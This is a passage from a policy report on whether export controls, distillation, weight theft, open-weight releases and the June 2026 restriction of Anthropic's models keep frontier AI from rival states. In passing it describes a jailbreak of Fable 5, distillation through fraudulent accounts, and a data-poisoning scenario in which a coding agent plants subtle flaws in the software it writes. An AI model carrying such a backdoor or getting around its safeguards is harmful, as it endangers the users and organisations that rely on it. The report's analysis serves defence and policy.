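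"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but enough to run one. If each copy of a model needed 16 chips, 760 chips could run 47 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. The rule restricts a Chinese AI developer much more than a hacking unit, which could rent what it needs without reaching the limit. It also depends on what the seller knows, so a front company that hides its Chinese owner might still evade it. The rule is weeks old, and nobody has measured its effect.

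### Smuggled and rented chips

A smuggler typically sets up or hires a company outside China, orders servers for a data centre in that country, and then ships them to China. This smuggling sometimes shows up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

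Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

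These ranges are wide, but even the low end of Epoch AI's shows that many chips get past the controls. The January 2026 decision lets the government license the sale of up to 900,000 H200s, which do about as many calculations per second as H100s. Sales at that cap would add more to China's compute than the median estimate for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, though actual sales may be much lower.

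Much less is known about renting chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to such chips. Johnson puts Megaspeed's chip deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and reports that some of the chips may have gone to China itself.

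*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure seems to be roughly what remains of American cloud companies' chips after American AI laboratories have taken their share, so it is an upper bound, not a likely value. But even the lower figure equals the median estimate for smuggled chips. Cloud companies know who their customers nominally are, and could narrow the range considerably by publishing the total compute they rent to Chinese companies.

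### How much compute China has

Anthropic argues for stricter controls partly on the ground that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, but the figures are well supported. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, which also favours the controls, gives the same percentages. It generously assumes that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell AI models, made its own estimate of less than 4 percent for 2026. It thinks the share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

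However, the 4 percent compares two companies' output in one year. It understates China's compute relative to the United States, because China also has Nvidia chips that it has bought or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. By this measure the United States has about seven times as much, and the gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. According to the report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

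Satellite images provide a check on a smaller scale. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on its buildings to estimate how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then considered which chips Huawei was likely to have available, and estimated that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

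| Estimate by | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | 4 percent |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026 | Less than 4 percent |
| Cottier and Bye | Horinger and Colossus 2 | 7 percent |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American AI compute since 2022 | About 14 percent |

Chinese officials and experts often quote a much higher share for China. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, cites a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who said that China has 21 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 percent. The 21 percent figure covers all kinds of computing, including ordinary servers that are of little use for training AI, so it doesn't contradict the lower figures.

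China had roughly two million H100-equivalents of total AI compute at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a figure of 2.7 million, which includes access to Western cloud services, and a second estimate of 2.8 million, based on how much computing Chinese companies seem to need. Its two estimates are close, but the author admits that the second involved a good deal of guessing.

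Chinese AI companies are seriously short of chips. They have to divide their supply between training new models, trying out ideas and serving customers, and Chinese executives name the lack of chips as their main constraint. Some observers think the shortage could eventually help these companies by forcing them to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic argues that finding such methods takes many experiments, which also need chips. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can do a lot with limited compute, though US officials and press reports allege that it trained its latest model on banned American chips.

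China's chip shortage hardly limits an intelligence agency with first claim on the country's chips. One percent of two million H100-equivalents is 20,000, enough to run 80,000 AI agents day and night if each used a quarter of a chip. Chip controls therefore delay the development of a better Chinese model more than they limit the state's use of the models it already has.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

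Critics argue that the controls will eventually defeat their own purpose. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips, and the government has a strong reason to subsidise an industry it needs. The technology consultancy Futurum estimates in *Escape Velocity* that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Futurum expects China to become largely independent in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Once that happened, American rules could no longer limit China's supply, and China could sell chips to Russia or North Korea as it pleased.

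Anthropic answers that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. The government launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a large investment fund for chips years before 2022, and would presumably have continued both without the controls. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits, and it struggles to make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI regards memory as Huawei's main bottleneck and expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

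Huawei has grown rapidly, but from a very small base, and revenue is a poor measure of computing power when buyers have few alternatives. The critics' argument also assumes that Nvidia's sales in China would take business from Huawei. Chinese companies now want more chips than they can get, so Huawei could probably sell everything it makes even if Nvidia could sell there freely. According to Anthropic, an executive at one large Chinese cloud company dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency.

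The critics will have a stronger case if Huawei solves its memory problem and can make more chips than Chinese customers want. Until then, the controls on chipmaking machines probably delay Chinese self-sufficiency more than the controls on chips hasten it. The long-term effect is uncertain because nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without either. Timing also matters, since a policy that held China back until 2030 but strengthened it afterwards would make sense to someone who expects the most dangerous AI before 2030, but not to someone who expects it later.

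### Copying through distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer trains its own model on the stronger one's answers. These may contain working programs, or show how the stronger model used tools to finish a long task, so the developer doesn't have to pay experts to write such examples. American companies forbid this and do not offer their best models in China, so a Chinese developer has to hide who is asking. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by SCSP, a Washington organisation that studies technological competition, describes "transfer stations" that pass requests to American models and hide where they came from. Many of the stations' customers may just want to use Claude or ChatGPT rather than distil them.

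Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Alibaba's campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and used almost 25,000 accounts. Together they made about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each averaged only 26, no more than a busy programmer might send. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and they cover only what it detected on its own service, so the total across all American models could be much larger.

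Each account looks normal on its own, so a company has to search for groups of accounts that behave alike, for instance by working through the same kinds of problem in turn. It can also show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a copier less to learn from. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that copying campaigns like these are illegal and to make it easier for American companies to share information about them. A House committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject by May 2026.

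None of this is likely to stop a determined copier. New accounts are cheap, and the copier keeps the answers it collected through accounts that are later closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and real requests from many different people are especially hard to recognise as a copying campaign. Chip controls might help a little, since a developer needs compute to train on the answers. A model offered only to selected partners is much harder to distil.

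Sources disagree about how much of the Chinese laboratories' ability comes from distillation. Anthropic attributes a large share to it, along with evasion of the chip controls and the laboratories' own talent. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own training datasets. SCSP is more careful, acknowledging real Chinese advances in engineering and warning that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of copying.

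Judging by the reported numbers, copying appears to be only part of the explanation. MiniMax made nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but SCSP's latest comparison uses a Moonshot model, Kimi K3, as China's best. DeepSeek, which came closest to the American frontier in January 2025, has by far the smallest reported campaign. The campaigns are also small compared with a model's full training data. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 words, the total would be about 29 billion words, while developers train the underlying models on trillions. But distillation is more useful at a later stage, when a model that already knows a great deal learns to write code, use tools and complete long tasks. A hacking agent needs those skills, so even a modest contribution could matter to a state.

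A model trained on another model's answers can copy only what those answers contain. If Claude refuses to write a program that breaks into a browser, its answers contain no such program. This may be one reason Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests but was far behind them in writing browser exploits.

### Stealing the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) is the standard guide to protecting model weights from theft. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and sets out five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the level before.

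| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individual hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

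RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. A top agency can combine flaws nobody else knows about with recruited employees, break-ins at the data centre and equipment it has tampered with before delivery. The developer has to keep the weights in constant use on thousands of machines and available to its researchers. SL5 would require completely isolated networks and special hardware that could run a model without ever releasing its weights. In 2024 nobody had such hardware at the scale a frontier model needs.

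One of RAND's simpler recommendations is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need 93 days at one megabit per second, which gives the developer much longer to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025. They work because the weights are far larger than the model's normal answers, but they don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

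Developers do not claim they can stop the most capable states. The security standard Anthropic applied in 2025 was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most insiders, and explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company with new methods or recruited staff. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year recommended SL2 for models that pass its thresholds for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, and SL4 only for models that could automate AI research. SL2 is meant to stop one skilled person, so a state agency should expect to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that companies have not fully implemented RAND's framework.

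RAND's levels describe attackers by their staff and money, and they were written when a complicated break-in took many skilled people. AI agents can now do much of that work cheaply, as the Zero Energy test showed. A criminal group with such agents may be able to do what RAND expected only of a state, and a state can attempt many more operations. Developers can use the same agents to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, and they have the newest models, so it isn't clear which side has gained more.

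As far as the public knows, no government has yet stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never find out. A government that already has access to a model, or can distil one cheaply, also has less reason to risk a major operation. The incentive to steal grows when developers share their best models with only a few partners, because theft is then the only quick way for others to get one.

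An intruder might prefer to tamper with a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario in which Chinese intelligence corrupts the training data of an American coding agent so that it puts subtle flaws into the software it writes for American organisations. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of quite different sizes. Such an attack could be worth more to a spy agency than a copy of the weights, and it requires no chips. Banerjee and Aarne think companies and governments give such attacks too little attention.

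In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created an export control on closed weights, in addition to those on chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. The control would have limited where American companies could store their weights abroad, but it would not have stopped theft.

### What open-weight releases change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. Anyone can also distil the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see or stop them. Only the limits on chips remain, and they hold a government back much less from running a finished model than from training one, because running it takes far fewer chips.

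Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

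Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is better than training the model to refuse, because a skilled user can train the refusal away. But someone with the weights can also train the missing knowledge back in, if they have good examples and people who know how to use them. An intelligence agency has both, including records of attacks that never appeared on the internet. A lone hacker would have to collect public examples and might do a poor job. So this safeguard, like most others, works better against individuals than against states.

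The supply of strong open-weight models may not last. Fedasiuk (2026) predicts in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download, and Anthropic also sees Chinese laboratories keeping their best work to themselves. In November, Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, to itself (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). Moonshot's release the same month shows that the change is uneven.

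If the trend continues, individuals and governments without AI industries will lose the most. The Chinese government would lose little, because it could still ask Chinese companies for access. American companies and foreign researchers would find it harder to learn what Chinese models can do, since outsiders could test models such as Kimi K3 thoroughly only because their weights were public.

### The frontier lag in late 2026

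Together, these barriers have left China's best models somewhat behind America's. SCSP measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158.

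The best American score rose by 21 points between January 2025 and that comparison, or a little more than one point a month. At that rate, five points would represent four or five months of progress. Other measures give broadly similar results.

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2026 | 5 points, or about 4 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's estimate, May 2026 | At least several months |
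| Open-weight models behind closed ones, according to AISI | 4 to 8 months |
| First complete success on The Last Ones, a cyber range | About 3 months |
| Exploits for 41 browser flaws | Kimi K3 wrote none, the best closed models an average of 20 |

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise puts the lag at "several months or more". The last row of the table can't be converted into months, but it may be the most relevant to espionage against well-defended targets. Two models can have similar average scores and still differ greatly on the hardest tasks. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released, so the true lag could be longer or shorter.

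The lag has been hard to predict. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones by the end of that year, but the gap on the index grew instead. The commentary also argued that America's more lasting advantage was its larger supply of chips, and that claim has held up better. China can be only months behind with a seventh of the compute partly because of distillation and rented chips, and partly because a follower can concentrate on methods the leader has already shown to work.

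If all three barriers held, the lag would plausibly grow, since Chinese laboratories would lose perhaps a third of their chips in China, an unknown amount of rented computing, and a cheap source of training data. It is hard to tell by how much. Anthropic forecasts a lead of one to two years if the United States closes the loopholes.

### China, Russia and North Korea

China is the only one of the three that can come close to the frontier on its own. The barriers have set it back several months and denied it a great deal of computing power, but they haven't kept strong models from its armed forces, which can run DeepSeek on Chinese chips. China doesn't have the best model when it first appears, or enough chips for its companies to train and sell models on the American scale.

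Russia's AI companies, including Yandex and Sberbank, do not compete at the frontier. The country relies on imported chips, which sanctions have made harder and more expensive to get but have not cut off. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, Russian technology companies had obtained H200s by late 2025 despite the ban, and 87 percent of the semiconductors that entered Russia in the last quarter of 2022 came through Hong Kong. The essay also warns that if China can buy more chips legally, smuggled ones may move on to Russia and Iran. A few racks of H200s could run a Chinese open-weight model, though they would not let Russia train a frontier one. Russian hackers have also opened accounts with American companies, as the group that stole drone software through Claude did, but they may lose those accounts at any time.

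North Korea has no AI industry of its own and no legal way to buy advanced chips, so it depends almost entirely on what others build. Money is a fairly small obstacle. A server with eight H200s costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. The country could hide a few such servers at home or rent machines abroad under false names, which its IT workers already use. There is no good public estimate of how much AI compute it has.

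The decisions of a few Chinese laboratories may affect North Korea more than American export controls do. As long as these laboratories publish models a few months behind the frontier, North Korean hackers can have nearly the same software as Chinese hackers, though with far fewer chips to run it on. If the laboratories stop publishing, North Korea will have to keep using older models, find a way into foreign companies' services, or persuade China or Russia to share newer models.

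## What happened when access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026

A government that cannot build or steal a frontier model may still be able to use one as an ordinary customer. Limits on chips do little to prevent this, so AI companies have their own rules about who may use their models and for what. In 2026 companies made these rules much stricter for their strongest models. In June the US government went further and barred foreigners from using two of those models for 18 days.

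### How companies choose their users

The simplest rule is a regional ban. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A company can enforce such a ban by checking a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card, but the ban mainly stops people who make little effort to get around it. A person in Shanghai can hide all three by paying one of the "transfer stations" that pass requests to American models, and an intelligence service can put its staff in an office abroad.

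In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. This shut out foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that were honest about their owners. An intelligence service can get around the rule by having a citizen of another country own its front company on paper. Anthropic says Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in spring 2026. If that is right, the rule did not keep out even a well-known company.

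Identity checks are a bigger obstacle for someone working alone than for an intelligence service. Suppose, for illustration, that a check catches 95 percent of false applications. A person with one false identity has a 5 percent chance of getting an account. An intelligence service that applies with 100 false identities has a more than 99 percent chance of getting at least one account, if the outcomes are independent. The service can also issue real passports, or pay people who already have suitable ones.

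With vetted access, a company approves particular customers and refuses everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has three levels, according to Claw Times. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, verified defenders get help with tasks such as analysing malware, and a small group that protects critical infrastructure gets a more permissive model. An individual criminal or a front company would struggle to pass as a power company, but an intelligence service could break into a real power company's network or recruit one of its employees.

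Filters apply to every request, whoever sends it, so a front company gains no advantage from its false identity. Anthropic's filters include classifiers, smaller AI systems that stop the main model from answering if a request looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter still hasn't reached anything dangerous. The company also tries to make any jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful help very hard to find. That difficulty could stop an individual, but a government can pay skilled people to search for months and keep what they find secret.

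### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave access to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model to approved customers. Priority went to companies critical to the internet and to people who maintain open-source software that hundreds of millions of others depend on, according to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026).

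The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

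Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. The aim was to fix as many flaws as possible before then, since neither governments nor individuals can exploit a flaw that no longer exists. By June, however, the partners needed more time to check flaws, report them and get the repairs installed than to find them.

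Adding partners also makes an intrusion more likely. If each partner had an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an intruder use the model, the chance of at least one intrusion that year would be about 39 percent with 50 partners and 87 percent with 200. The intruder would get the model's answers but not its weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse by closing the account if it noticed.

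### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong filters against hacking and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

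The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than the chips that run them.

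The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but the next day David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and that Amodei had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. White House officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

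Albergotti reports another possible reason for the order, citing one anonymous person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use, as well as Fable 5. But the source did not identify the group or say how it gained access, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter in their discussions of the jailbreak and the controls.

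Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The results were minor, and other public models could produce them without a jailbreak. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a law with a fair and transparent process.

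Some people suspected a political motive, since Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that defence secretary Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. Sacks denied any connection. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later also suggests that it was worried about more than one company.

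### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

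Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code, so it is doubtful that Fable's answers release any technology. The government could reply that foreign companies can use the answers to copy the model by distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can work out much of the source code from it.

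Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but untested. Model weights fit the law best, but a control on weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak. Individual answers might also count as technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, according to War on the Rocks, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before a court settled the question.

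### The limits on GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations, according to *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026). The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 partners. The government had approved each one individually, according to The Next Web.

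OpenAI said that it had limited the release at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called the arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, write that the administration appeared to "strong-arm" OpenAI. OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models in one evening, so it had reason to think carefully before refusing. It also objected to making such a process the "long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

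The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | A few Glasswing partners | The public | Not released |
| 12 to 26 June | Offline for customers | Offline | Not released |
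| 26 to 30 June | Over 100 approved US organisations | Offline | About 20 approved partners |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations | The public, worldwide | The public, later in July |

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

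Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Their draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account is correct, Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first criterion. If agreed criteria had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same question.

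### Whether any adversary lost anything

The order probably didn't keep adversaries from getting the abilities described in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the report and the models could check it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

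The order makes more sense as a precaution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that got past all of Fable's filters would give an attacker abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Anthropic expects someone to find such a jailbreak eventually. If a state had already found one, the shutdown would have prevented its use. But that protection lasted only 18 days, and the new classifier was designed to block one technique that apparently gave attackers little help.

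The shutdown may also have interrupted distillation. Anyone copying Fable at the rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign in the spring would have lost about 12 million exchanges with the model, but could have kept copying Anthropic's older models. Nobody has published evidence that any foreign laboratory or hacking unit had to change its plans.

On 16 July, about two weeks after the controls ended, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The release shows how quickly a restriction on general ability can lose its value, but it isn't evidence about the effect of these controls, because Moonshot must have been working on Kimi K3 long before June.

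Glasswing probably denied adversaries more than the June order did. A state hacking unit that could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards may have been only a month behind Mythos Preview, while one that relied on Chinese models was three months behind, judging by when each model first finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. The delay was longer for attacks on well-protected browsers. These estimates assume that no state had secretly obtained Mythos Preview, though the White House reportedly suspected that one had.

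Since July, companies have generally offered strong models to the public with filters and kept the least restricted versions for vetted users. OpenAI has released its Astra models this way, although with their safeguards off they can break into much better protected networks than Mythos Preview could in April. The companies, and apparently the government, now rely mainly on filters to prevent misuse. This is reasonable for individuals but riskier for states, because a state that gets past the filters can use a frontier model without stealing it.

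### The cost to allies

At first, the order did not exempt allies. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had to stop mid-task. They also report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Allied leaders raised the issue at a G7 summit in France that week but won no concessions, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Models Trying to Replace Fable* (2026).

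Everyone could use Fable again from 1 July, but foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to American organisations in September, according to the website mythos.one. The June order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so foreign partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. But an electricity company in an allied country may have been using an older model than its American counterparts to defend itself against the same Russian or Chinese hackers.

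A ban based on nationality mainly affects people who are honest about theirs. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, a German hospital's security team would have lost access, while a foreign agent with an American passport would have kept it. Parts of the US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

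Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real security concern, even if the response was mistaken. The order also cut off American customers, which supports this view. But a European government deciding whether to depend on an American model has to plan for the next interruption, whatever the reason.

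### Tiered access or independence

Tiered access would give users different versions of a model, depending on how much the developer or its government trusts them. An allied cyber agency might get the full model, a vetted hospital a version for finding and fixing flaws, and the public a filtered version. With tiered access, the government and Anthropic would not have had to choose in June between giving everyone access and giving it to no one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports several layers of controls, including on access to running models, because people will find a way around any single one.

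Any list of trusted countries will offend those left off it, as the United States found when it tried something similar in 2025. That January, the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for exports of chips and of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Eighteen close allies got the best terms. Some allies in the middle group objected strongly, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May.

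Vetting also gets harder as the number of users grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. If 200,000 had access and one in a thousand was a front or had been compromised, 200 hostile users would get in. Tiered access is therefore better suited to giving defenders a head start of a few months than to keeping hostile states out permanently.

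Critics think restrictions will drive other countries to build their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis, so Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

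The comparison with satellite navigation helps explain why allies want independence, but it is weaker evidence that they can achieve it. A navigation system stays useful for years once its satellites are in orbit, while a frontier model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. They think most countries should instead negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours, and be ready to run open-weight models on their own machines. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that countries also identify something the United States needs from them. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips.

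Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, claims that the ban pushed European and Asian customers towards other suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to China. The evidence for such a shift is thin. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese models handled 57 percent of the text that American firms processed in one week in July through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. But the article is about price. A million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from one of DeepSeek's models, so these firms had a good reason to switch even without a ban.

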